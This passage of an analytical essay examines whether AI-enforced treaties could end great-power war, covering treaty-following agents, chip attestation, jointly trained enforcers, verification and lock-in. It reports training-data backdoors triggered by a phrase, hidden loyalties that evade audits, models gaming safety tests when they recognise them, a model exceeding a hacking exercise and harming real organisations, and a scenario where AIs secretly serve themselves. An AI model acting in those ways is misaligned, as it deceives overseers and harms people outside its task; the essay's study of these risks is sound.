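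Suppose two governments sign a treaty banning cyberattacks on each other's power grids. During a crisis, a general asks an AI agent bound by the treaty to slow the rival's mobilisation. The agent compares possible plans, rejects any that involve the power grid, and carries out one of the others. If the general explicitly orders an attack on the grid, the agent refuses but continues to obey lawful orders. An army made up mostly of such agents could not carry out the attack even if its commanders wanted to.

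The main attraction of these treaties is that a country would not have to watch everything a rival's army did. Arms control forces governments to choose between revealing too little to reassure their rivals and revealing so much that they weaken themselves. If a rival could confirm once that a country's AI agents follow the treaty, it would have less need to see their orders. According to the article, well-designed agents might also avoid exploiting loopholes and hold a leading country to its promises to share the benefits of AI.

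Such a treaty could prohibit more than attacks on power grids. *Treaty-Following AI* lists possible limits on automated AI research that moves too fast to control, agents hiding their reasoning in coded messages, the pre-emptive use of force, and help for coups against foreign governments. Several of these limits would address the sudden shifts in power that make a declining state want to attack.

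The technique is a modest extension of what AI companies already do. They train models to follow a written "constitution" or "model spec", and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, partly on the basis that its training data included the laws of war. These examples don't show that an AI would follow the law more reliably than a human staff, and the article acknowledges that technical problems remain.

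If the treaty's meaning is disputed, the agents could apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the treaty could set out special rules and create its own tribunal. The article favours treating each agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that state would be responsible if the agent broke the treaty. It argues that AI systems need not be made legal persons.

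Treaty-following agents restrain a power only in what it does through them. A state could keep a few agents without the restriction, or split a forbidden project among a hundred agents so that each agent's task looked harmless. The article also does not cover agents that private companies deploy. This approach therefore needs some way to find out which AI systems a country is running.

### Chips that show what they are running

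Hardware guarantees could help enforce a treaty. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each AI chip. When the chip starts up, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it loaded and signs the fingerprint with its key. An inspector can use a matching public key to confirm which program is running, without seeing the data it is processing. A stricter chip would refuse to load any software that both powers had not approved. A sealed case could erase the key if anyone tried to open it.

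Inspectors would not need to test every chip. If 1% of a country's declared chips had altered software, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them 99.3% of the time. But sampling would miss chips that the inspectors didn't know about, such as those made in a secret factory or bought before the treaty and hidden. The powers would therefore also have to track chip factories and large uses of electricity. They might have to start years in advance, since Patell and Guest expect the mechanisms to take several years to develop.

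The chip manufacturer would also have to be trustworthy, because it could keep copies of the keys and forge signatures for its own government. Rival powers could reduce this danger by building the chips in a jointly run factory.

### Building a successor together

The powers could also design the enforcing AI jointly. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that each side's AIs could train a successor together, inspect each other's weights, or hold the successor's weights in joint custody. For joint custody, the powers could encrypt the weights and split the key so that neither half revealed anything by itself. Both powers would then have to supply their halves to start the successor.

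Splitting the key prevents theft but not sabotage. One side might slip examples into the training data that teach the successor to favour that side whenever a certain phrase appears. The other side's AIs would search for such examples but might not recognise them, and the successor could behave perfectly in every test that left out the phrase. The essay concedes that this is possible but replies that large-scale concealment is hard. That argument is stronger for hidden armies than for a few altered documents among billions. The powers could make sabotage harder by agreeing on the whole training set in advance and ordering the data with a jointly generated random number, but they would still have to trust their ability to spot a poisoned document.

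A jointly built AI has one clear advantage over an AI that belongs to one power, which is that nobody has to prove a rival's system is honest. Each side sees how the joint AI is built from the start, and this may be easier than working out the motives of a finished AI.

### Keeping the terms for a million years

A treaty that lasts for thousands of centuries must survive damage to its records. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that this problem is nearly solved. If a computer stores several copies of a text, compares them regularly and replaces any copy that disagrees with the majority, random errors almost never survive. Suppose each copy of a clause has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks. With three copies, most will be corrupted at about 3 in 10,000 checks. With five copies, this happens about once in 100,000 checks, and with eleven, less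 than once in two billion. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

An earthquake or a meteor could destroy every copy in one building. If copies were kept on several continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could erase the treaty.

A treaty's meaning is harder to preserve than its words. It may be unclear whether a ban on nuclear weapons covers a device that nobody had imagined when the powers signed the ban. Finnveden and his co-authors propose storing whole minds as well as texts. Before the treaty came into force, an AI would discuss hundreds of borderline cases with the people who wrote it, until the AI could reliably predict how they would judge a new one. If a difficult case arose ten thousand years later, the enforcer would start a fresh copy of that AI, tell it what it needed to know about the modern world, and ask for its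 judgement.

Because the briefing could mislead the copy, the enforcer could start several copies, brief each one differently, and let them debate before voting. If eleven copies each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. But if the original AI had misunderstood the treaty, all the copies would share the mistake, and voting would not correct it.

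For everyday work, the enforcer could regularly reset its agents to a thoroughly tested version. Newer copies with less context would supervise the agents that needed long experience. These supervisors might not be able to assess every decision, but they could stop a catastrophic one. An extremely cautious institution could also refuse to consider any question that might change its values, even if this halted philosophy and technological progress.

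Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information can be stored and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less certain that anyone can build AI that shares the intended values and keeps them, though they know of no convincing reason total stability would be impossible. Past governments have often fallen to foreign invasion, coups, new technology or the death of a leader. An AI institution would not age or need human soldiers who might desert, and at technological maturity no new invention could overturn it.

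*AGI and Lock-In* argues that an institution that uses AI to enforce a treaty could last at least millions of years, but only if most of the world's economic and military power stands behind it. The institution would also need enough surveillance to stop anyone from secretly building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution.

These requirements describe a single dominant institution, but powers with conflicting values could still create it together. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the powers could design AIs to embody a compromise and give them the military means to enforce it. The institution would not need to be very stable at the start, because it could make itself more stable over time. If a treaty has a 10% chance of lapsing in its first century, and the enforcer halves that chance each century afterwards, the treaty has about an 81% chance of never lapsing. If the chance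 stayed at 10% per century, the treaty would almost certainly lapse within a hundred centuries.

### Whole designs compared

The most conservative design lets several sovereign powers keep their own weapons and relies on mutual deterrence, helped by better monitoring. It requires balanced growth, frequent inspections and perhaps self-commitment devices. Leaders would find it familiar, and no power would have to put its survival in the hands of a machine it did not control. But the powers would still have the means to fight, so the treaty would only make war less likely.

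The Universal Global Peace Treaty, which John Draper (2020) proposes in *Optimising society to constrain risk of war*, is more ambitious politically but less ambitious technically. Draper points out that states rarely declare war any more, yet conflicts such as those over Kashmir and Korea persist. He fears that a war directed or enabled by a superintelligence could become a total war. The treaty would help to end existing wars and prevent new ones through what he calls "conforming instrumentalism", which roughly means that states and AIs would keep the peace because peace served their own goals.

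Self-interest alone would not solve the commitment problem, but the design could complement the others. A treaty that nearly every state had already signed would be a natural one for treaty-following agents to obey, and smaller countries might accept it more readily than a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty and design a common successor, Consensus-1, that is supposed to serve both countries. The two governments gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI, moving at the same pace so that neither gains a temporary advantage. This version ends badly because neither country's AI was really working for its government, and Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it.

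| Design | Who controls the weapons | What stops a cheat | What must go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced deterrence | Each power | Retaliation by rivals | Rivals see the breach in time |
| Treaty-following agents | Each power, through its agents | The agents refuse | No power keeps unrestricted agents |
| Universal Global Peace Treaty | Each power | The benefits of staying at peace | Every power keeps finding peace worthwhile |
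| Common successor, as in *AI 2027* | The shared AI | The shared AI intervenes | The shared AI serves its human founders |

Governments could probably agree on balanced deterrence soonest, but a shared AI that worked as intended would be the hardest arrangement to break. Neither design is obviously better, because in the earlier worked example the ease of reaching a settlement mattered about as much as how long it lasted. The powers may not have to choose if they can start with deterrence and move to a shared AI later. A loose treaty would lower the risk while they learned how to build something more durable. The handover would be dangerous, since a power that suspected the new enforcer of favouring its rival would have to act before the enforcer took command.

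### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but not agreed to anything close to these designs. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026) reported that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. Leaving them out may have made the talks easier, but any hardware guarantee would depend on both countries sharing some control over chips.

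Within a week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American version refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese version uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A crisis line would help most with accidents, since it lets a government ask whether an attack is real before responding, but it does not restrict what either side may build.

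On 20 November, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent told reporters that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Eight days later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

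The agreement on human involvement would reduce the danger of automated retaliation, but it seems to forbid the strongest version of an AI-enforced treaty, in which an AI commands its own military and punishes cheating without asking anyone. If the AI needed human approval before acting, the cheating power could withhold it. The powers could avoid this by letting the victim's government approve the response, or by using agents that can only refuse orders. Refusing to carry out an unlawful attack does not take the decision to use force away from humans in the way that launching an attack does.

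Researchers in both countries are also working on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine how the two countries could check each other's AI safety commitments, and the limits of such checks. Work on verification is probably the most useful step towards an AI-enforced treaty that the two countries could take now, because balanced growth, treaty-following agents and a jointly built enforcer would all require each side to know what AI systems the other is running.

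## Whether such treaties could bring the risk close to zero

An AI-enforced treaty could end the recurring risk of war only if five conditions were met. The powers would have to sign it before one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage or started a war. The enforcing AIs would have to do what the treaty says. Somebody would have to notice violations in time. The enforcing AIs would also have to be safe from capture, and the terms would have to stay acceptable as values, resources and participants changed. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all five would be about 33%.

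In the earlier example with a 1% risk this century, removing a tenth of the present danger was worth about ten centuries if there was a one-in-a-hundred chance that the risk would later drop to one in a million. With a one-in-three chance, it would be worth more than 300 centuries. But while the powers need to sign in time and build a faithful enforcer only once, they have to detect cheating, protect the enforcer and live with the terms for as long as the treaty lasts. Even a small chance of failure in each century would eventually end the settlement.

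### Signing in time

The powers gain most from a deal while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but rising stakes may lead to war before they agree on one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue this against people who want the United States to build superintelligence first. They accept these advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack its data centres and chip factories before it could succeed. The two governments might also expect the war to stay limited, since a cyberattack or conventional strike seems less likely than a nuclear one to provoke full-scale retaliation.

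In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the winner of the race ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Suppose such a strike would reliably stop the race and leave both powers with their present 10 units. A power with a chance p of winning values the race at 10,000^p units, so it prefers to strike when its chance is below 25%, because 10,000^0.25 = 10.

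A deal that gave the weaker power 11 units would be even better for it. Its rival has a 75% chance of winning and values the race at 1,000 units, so nearly 9,000 units remain for the two to share. Rising stakes therefore give the weaker power a motive to attack, but a deal that benefits both is still possible. War becomes likely if the weaker power does not believe the stronger one will keep its word.

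Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), self-interest can lead states to pause, but only if they think losing control of a superintelligence would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning the race.

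A simplified version of the game shows why. Two equally capable states can each race or pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, which reduces both states' payoffs by C. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% figure from expert surveys. If both states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning.

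| What the rival does | Value of racing | Value of pausing | Pausing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) | 0.5 | C is above about 2 |
| Races | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.1 − 0.135C | C is above about 22 |

Between those values, each state does best by copying the other. A government that thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as supremacy would be good will pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and race if it does not. If that ratio is below 2, both race. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and polls as signs that the perceived cost is rising, including a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It is less clear whether governments share that view, and an AI with goals of its own might not mind humans losing control.

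Governments could also wait too long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it afterwards. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, a hidden cluster of 100 similar chips could train it after a little over six years of progress at the slower rate, or less than two at the faster. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so governments may recognise it only after passing it.

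A halt to AI development would provide more time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a halt led by the United States and China. It estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. But a halt would delay the AI that is supposed to enforce a permanent settlement. A halt is compatible with such a settlement only if AI well short of superintelligence could enforce it, or if the halt ended with the powers jointly building an AI to do so.

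I think this premise is the most likely of the five to fail. A deal that suits both sides probably exists, but governments have so far agreed to little more than talks, and Barnett points out that a war between the United States and China would end even the talks.

### Trusting the enforcer

Before arming an AI, the powers would want to test it, and tests are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise them. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The problem would affect both sides of a treaty. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such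 awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

Recognising a test can change what a model does. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

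However, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six OpenAI models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated aim was correct. A test may therefore measure a model's guess about what the examiners want.

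Suppose the powers think there is a 10% chance that an enforcer is disloyal, meaning that it secretly favours one side, and they have a test that exposes 90% of disloyal enforcers that do not realise they are being tested. If disloyal enforcers never recognise the test, one that passes has about a 1% chance of being disloyal. If they recognise it 80% of the time and then behave well, passing lowers the chance only from 10% to about 8%. More tests help little if the enforcer would recognise those too.

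A signatory might plant the disloyalty on purpose. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside audits mostly missed a loyalty hidden in a model, even when the auditors knew whom it served. Checks of the training data did better. That result favours a jointly built enforcer, whose training data both sides could inspect, over a finished AI that one side presents for approval.

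An AI can also mistake reality for a test. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An enforcer that reasoned this way might start a real war, believing it was a drill.

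Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, and rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic made these judgements about its own models with full access to them, whereas a rival government would have less access and more reason for suspicion.

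OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes making tests more realistic by replaying real conversations with a new model in place of the old one. This should work well for everyday AI behavior. But there are no records of a superpower trying to break out of an AI-enforced treaty, so the powers would have to invent the test scenarios that matter most.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and concludes that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to erode. The experts disagreed about whether staged temptations reveal anything meaningful about a model. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were already weakening.

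A trustworthy enforcer may still be possible. Researchers may learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings, and the powers could limit the damage from a flawed enforcer by giving it a narrow task. But good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that an enforcer could be trusted with an army, and the powers may have to decide before better evidence exists.

### Catching a violation in time

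Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly start with chips, because chips are easier to verify than intentions. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Intelligence agencies would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Interviews with researchers would help verify that nobody was working on banned methods.

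Those limits are strict, so a forbidden site could be small. A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second would take about 32 years to reach 10^24 operations, and 400 such chips would take about a month. Scher and colleagues think their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they say advances in AI could weaken it.

Some violations may be impossible to rule out. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of an AI model an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Each signatory would have to assume that the others had kept a copy of every dangerous AI they ever built. Governments might also refuse to open military data centres to foreign inspectors, but Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of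 their nuclear sites under START despite deep mistrust. Signatories could use satellite images, power use and supply records to monitor some of the places that inspectors never enter.

The best reply is that verification needs only to be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Suppose a secret attempt to overpower the other signatories takes five years, and inspectors have a 40% chance of noticing it in any year. The chance that it stays hidden for all five is 0.6^5, or about 8%. In Moorhouse's example, even a power that valued every unit of resources equally would need about a 50% chance of success before it cheated, and a cautious one about 92%, so neither would try. An old AI hidden on a portable drive would not change this much, because its owner would still need chips, factories and weapons to threaten an enforcer with far more of all three.

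That reply depends on breakouts being slow. If new technology cut the preparation time from five years to six months, the chance of staying hidden would rise to about 77%. A cautious government would still comply, but an AI that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would not. The treaty therefore has to limit how quickly anyone could break out, as well as what they may build. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this by restricting enrichment so that Iran would need about a year, instead of a few months, to produce enough material for a bomb.

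Inspectors can also report violations that never happened. If an automated system made one false accusation per century on average, the chance of at least one in any given century would be 63%. An enforcer that immediately imposed the full punishment could then cause the war it was supposed to prevent. If it started with questions, then moved to inspections and small penalties, most of these errors would do little harm, but a fast breakout would not leave enough time for these steps.

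### Who controls the enforcer

Control of an enforcer able to defeat any signatory would be extremely valuable. Moorhouse hopes that joint design could make an AI enforcer tamper-proof, but then nobody could correct it if it made mistakes. Giving a person or committee the power to change it would make them the obvious target for anyone who wanted to control it.

The powers could require unanimous consent for any change. If each signatory independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a necessary repair, the repair goes ahead 81% of the time with two signatories and 12% of the time with twenty. A majority rule would make repairs easier, but would also let a majority turn the enforcer against everyone else without breaking any rule.

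The American federation shows how dangerous that prospect can be. The states had created a common government and given it an army. In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency under the agreed rules, with about 40% of the popular vote and without appearing on the ballot in most of the South. Eleven slave states eventually left because they believed their opponents had taken over the federal government and would use it against slavery. Several hundred army officers resigned to fight for them, and the war killed more than 600,000 people.

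AI soldiers designed to obey the US Constitution would not have changed sides, which might have deterred the Southern rebellion or ended it quickly. But they would not have removed the South's fear of how an elected government might use the army. To remove that fear, the founders would have had to ban some uses of the army no matter who won elections, and in 1787 the slave states would have insisted that the ban protect slavery.

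The European Union has avoided this problem because it has much less power to capture. Its members kept their own armies, and it enforces its rules with court judgments and fines. Whoever controlled its institutions still could not conquer a member, and an unhappy member can leave, as Britain did peacefully in 2020. No two members have fought a war against each other. NATO, nuclear weapons and American troops also help to explain this, so it is uncertain how much the Union contributed. The Union could not itself have stopped a member that was determined to attack.

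Capture could also come from inside a signatory. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government able to control a superintelligence would hold unprecedented power over its own citizens, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. If the AIs that negotiated the treaty were loyal to leaders instead of countries, the leaders could agree to protect each other's rule forever, and such a treaty might still be very effective at preventing war.

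### Terms that outlive their authors

The main arms control treaties of the nuclear age did not last long. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Soviet Union no longer existed when the United States gave notice in December 2001, arguing that it needed defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states, which had never been part of the treaty. The treaty ended in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

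New START came into force in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

The two treaties lasted about 45 years in total, or roughly four endings per century of treaty life. That is more than four thousand times the lapse rate of 0.1% per century assumed in the earlier worked example. The comparison is too harsh because I chose two treaties that failed, while the Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961. Neither failure led to a war. But the record gives no reason to expect a treaty between sovereign powers to last for thousands of centuries, unless something about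 AI makes it very different.

How a treaty ends also depends on what its members built while it was in force. In 1952, a fifty-year treaty put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under common control. It expired in July 2002, a few weeks after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended, and few people noticed. The European institutions had already absorbed its functions, so no member had anything to gain from its end.

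An AI-enforced treaty could have no exit clause, but this would not help much if the powers kept their own weapons. Suppose A and B split a prize worth 100 equally, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever won. If A's chance of winning later rises from 50% to 80%, it can expect 70 from war and will demand new terms regardless of the treaty. But if a joint enforcer holds all the serious weapons, A's growth does not improve its chance of winning, so the equal split survives even if it comes to seem unfair.

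A joint enforcer would therefore need much less continuing consent, which makes it more stable but also more dangerous to people who dislike the terms. The United States Constitution of 1787 protected the slave trade from any ban until 1808, gave slave states extra seats in Congress for the people they enslaved, and required other states to return those who escaped. Enslaved people had no part in writing it. An incorruptible enforcer of those terms would have kept returning people to slavery for as long as the slave states could block an amendment. Less cruel terms can also outlast the reasons for them. Under the Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The largest state had about twelve times as many people as the smallest in 1790, and has nearly seventy times as many now.

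A settlement among superintelligent powers would probably favour its founders in the same way, since the shares would reflect how strong each power was at signing. Countries without advanced AI might get very little, and people not yet born would have no say. Even those with a claim might sell it too cheaply. Moorhouse cites 1990s Russia, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

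Moorhouse discusses safeguards for early deals of all kinds, most of which could apply to treaties. The signatories could let a future AI they agree on cancel terms that were clearly unwise given what the signatories could have known when they signed. They could also cap the share of future resources that an early deal may commit. A treaty that divided only a tenth of the resources within reach would leave the rest for wiser people to allocate, but the powers could still fight over it. A cancellation clause has a similar drawback, because anyone who could influence the future AI's judgement could end the treaty.

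The least risky compromise may be to make the ban on war permanent and leave the treaty's other terms open to amendment. The ban would favor whoever holds the most when it begins, but people would still have a peaceful way to change the other terms.

### A singleton by another name

A joint enforcer that could defeat any signatory and held them all to an agreed division of territory would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if it never set taxes. Several powers whose AI agents all refused to break the same treaty would come close to being a singleton, much like Bostrom's example of a self-enforcing moral code.

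I think a treaty that succeeds completely is bound to resemble a singleton. The risk is close to zero only if no power could ever start a catastrophic war, and in that case something is constraining them all, however many governments there are. The important questions are then how much the constraint covers and who can change it, since a singleton that only prevents war would be very different from a world dictatorship.

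The powers could build one jointly owned enforcer, or each could run its own and enforce the terms on the others. Suppose each enforcer has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would make it turn against the treaty. With three separate enforcers, any two of which could stop the third, failure requires at least two flawed ones. If the flaws are independent, the probability of that is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single enforcer. But three armed enforcers could also fight each other by mistake. If that added 0.01% to the risk in each century, it would cancel the advantage after about a hundred centuries. If all three came from similar training, they might share the same flaw, and having three would then reduce the risk very little.

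| | One jointly owned enforcer | Several powers that each enforce the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A flaw or capture at the start that nobody can undo | Accidents, breakouts and shifts in power that recur |
| Effect of unequal growth | Little, because the enforcer holds the weapons | Stronger powers demand new terms |
| Protection for small countries | Strong if the treaty names them | Depends on having an ally among the powers |
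| Freedom to leave or live differently | Only what the treaty allows | People may be able to move to a rival power |
| Correcting a bad treaty | Hard, and impossible if nobody can change the enforcer | Easier, but possibly through threats or war |

Moorhouse values the freedom that several powers provide. A single ruler could impose narrow values on everyone and leave them nowhere else to go, whereas with even two systems people could compare them and trade. A joint enforcer could preserve some of this freedom by guaranteeing a right to emigrate and leaving each power's internal affairs alone. This would protect variety between the powers. But the treaty would also keep each government safe from invasion, so people trapped under one would be unprotected unless the enforcer could act against a signatory that refused to let them leave.

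The powers could also combine the two designs by giving a joint enforcer most of the weapons while each kept a small force that could survive an attack and retaliate. If the enforcer turned on them, they could still punish it, provided that it valued something they could destroy. But several powers would still hold a few weapons capable of enormous destruction, with some chance of an accident in every century. Giving up these weapons would remove that chance, but also the last defence against a mistake in the enforcer's design. The powers could reasonably keep them for the first few centuries, while they learned whether the enforcer was trustworthy, and agree in advance on what evidence would persuade them to disarm.

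## Powers spread across many star systems

If all the signatories were on Earth, an enforcer there could reach any of them within hours. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, is about 4.25 light years away, so a message sent there could not get a reply for at least eight and a half years. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across. If settlers from several powers spread among its stars, distant powers could not inspect, warn or punish one another quickly, and the risk of war would depend largely on what the settlers took with them.

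### What distance does to enforcement

The astronomer Ćirković (2019) argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that communication delays would begin to have the effects that pessimists about space fear only when they reach thousands of years, as across a galaxy, or millions, as between galaxies. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours. Delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars resemble those ancient empires faced, especially if people come to live much longer.

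The comparison with ancient empires is too optimistic if industry grows quickly. Suppose a settlement at Proxima starts building a forbidden weapon, and an honest inspector reports it at once. The report takes 4.25 years to reach the Sun, and a force travelling at half the speed of light needs another 8.5 years to get there. If the settlement's industry doubles every year, it will be nearly 7,000 times larger when the force arrives. For a settlement 1,000 light years away, the response would take 3,000 years. Slowing down breakouts could make a treaty on Earth enforceable, but it would not help with delays this long, so enforcement has to be local.

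If the powers are patient, distance does less to weaken the threat of eventual punishment. In the earlier example of yearly retaliation, a power gained from cheating only if it valued each year less than 83% as much as the year before. That threshold rises to about 93% if retaliation begins 13 years after the breach, and to 99.6% if it begins after 1,000 years. An AI that hardly discounted the future would still have a reason to comply, provided the punishment still worked after so long.

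*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more permanent version of the problem. If many independent groups send waves of settlers in different directions, global coordination could become permanently infeasible. The report lists this alongside human extinction as an event that fixes part of the long-term future. Such waves are hard to call back. If settlers travel at 90% of the speed of light without stopping, a radio message sent 100 years after their departure needs 900 years to catch them. At 99%, it needs 9,900 years. A power that wanted to stay dominant would therefore have to control who leaves.

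### Two opposite effects of spreading out

Suppose humanity lives in N star systems, and in each century a disaster strikes each system independently with probability q. If the disasters stay local, the chance of losing every system in the same century is

q^N

If a disaster that starts in any one system destroys all the others as well, the chance of losing everything is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each of a billion systems has a one-in-a-million chance (q) of a disaster per century, the chance of losing them all to local disasters in a century is 1 in 10^6,000,000,000, which is effectively zero. But people would set off about 1,000 disasters per century, or one every five weeks. If each disaster spread everywhere, surviving the century would require having none, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10^434.

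The local formula applies to weapons whose damage stays at the target, such as nuclear bombs or a beam that burns one planet. Even a war that killed everyone around one star would count as local. The spreading formula applies to weapons that travel onward by themselves and that nobody can stop. The usual example is self-replicating machines, which could turn the matter of each system they conquer into more machines. Much more speculatively, some physicists have considered a disturbance in the laws of physics that would expand at the speed of light, taking 100,000 years to cross the galaxy and arriving without warning. Nobody knows whether such a disturbance is possible or whether anyone could cause it.

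In a reply to Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Toby Ord assumed that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. In his model, survivors can resettle the lost planets unless every planet is destroyed in the same century.

| Settled planets | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total risk per century |
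|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 63% | 63% |

The risk is lowest at six planets. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but any mixture of the two dangers produces a similar pattern, in which the first few settlements provide most of the safety and later ones mostly add danger.

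A constant risk of extinction rules out lasting safety, but expanding to more star systems could provide it if every disaster were confined to one system. If each system had a 10% chance of disaster per century, adding one system per century would give humanity an 89% chance of surviving forever. This assumes that disasters are independent, which they would not be if every system ran a copy of the same flawed AI.

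If disasters can spread between star systems, the risk in each system has to fall as fast as the number of systems grows. Keeping the total risk at 0.01% per century across a billion systems requires a risk of 1 in 10 trillion per century in each. Ord thinks that getting the risk down to 1% per century might not be very hard, but he is less sure that anyone could get it as low as 1 in 10 trillion. He notes that the actual risk has to be this low, but nobody has to be equally certain that it is. He also suspects that the total risk depends on the number of independently governed systems rather than the number of people, because a well-run system can restrain its most reckless citizens.

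### Arguments that expansion brings lasting danger

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would make human extinction more likely. As Stone recalls the argument, the point of no return is a self-sustaining colony on Mars, whose culture would drift away from Earth's and whose actions Earth could no longer control. Ćirković thinks it is naive to expect a Mars colony to be more likely than life on Earth to lead to deadly conflict. Quick communication between Earth and Mars would not guarantee control, but it would allow inspections and crisis talks, so a rivalry between them would be much more like today's rivalries than like one between distant stars.

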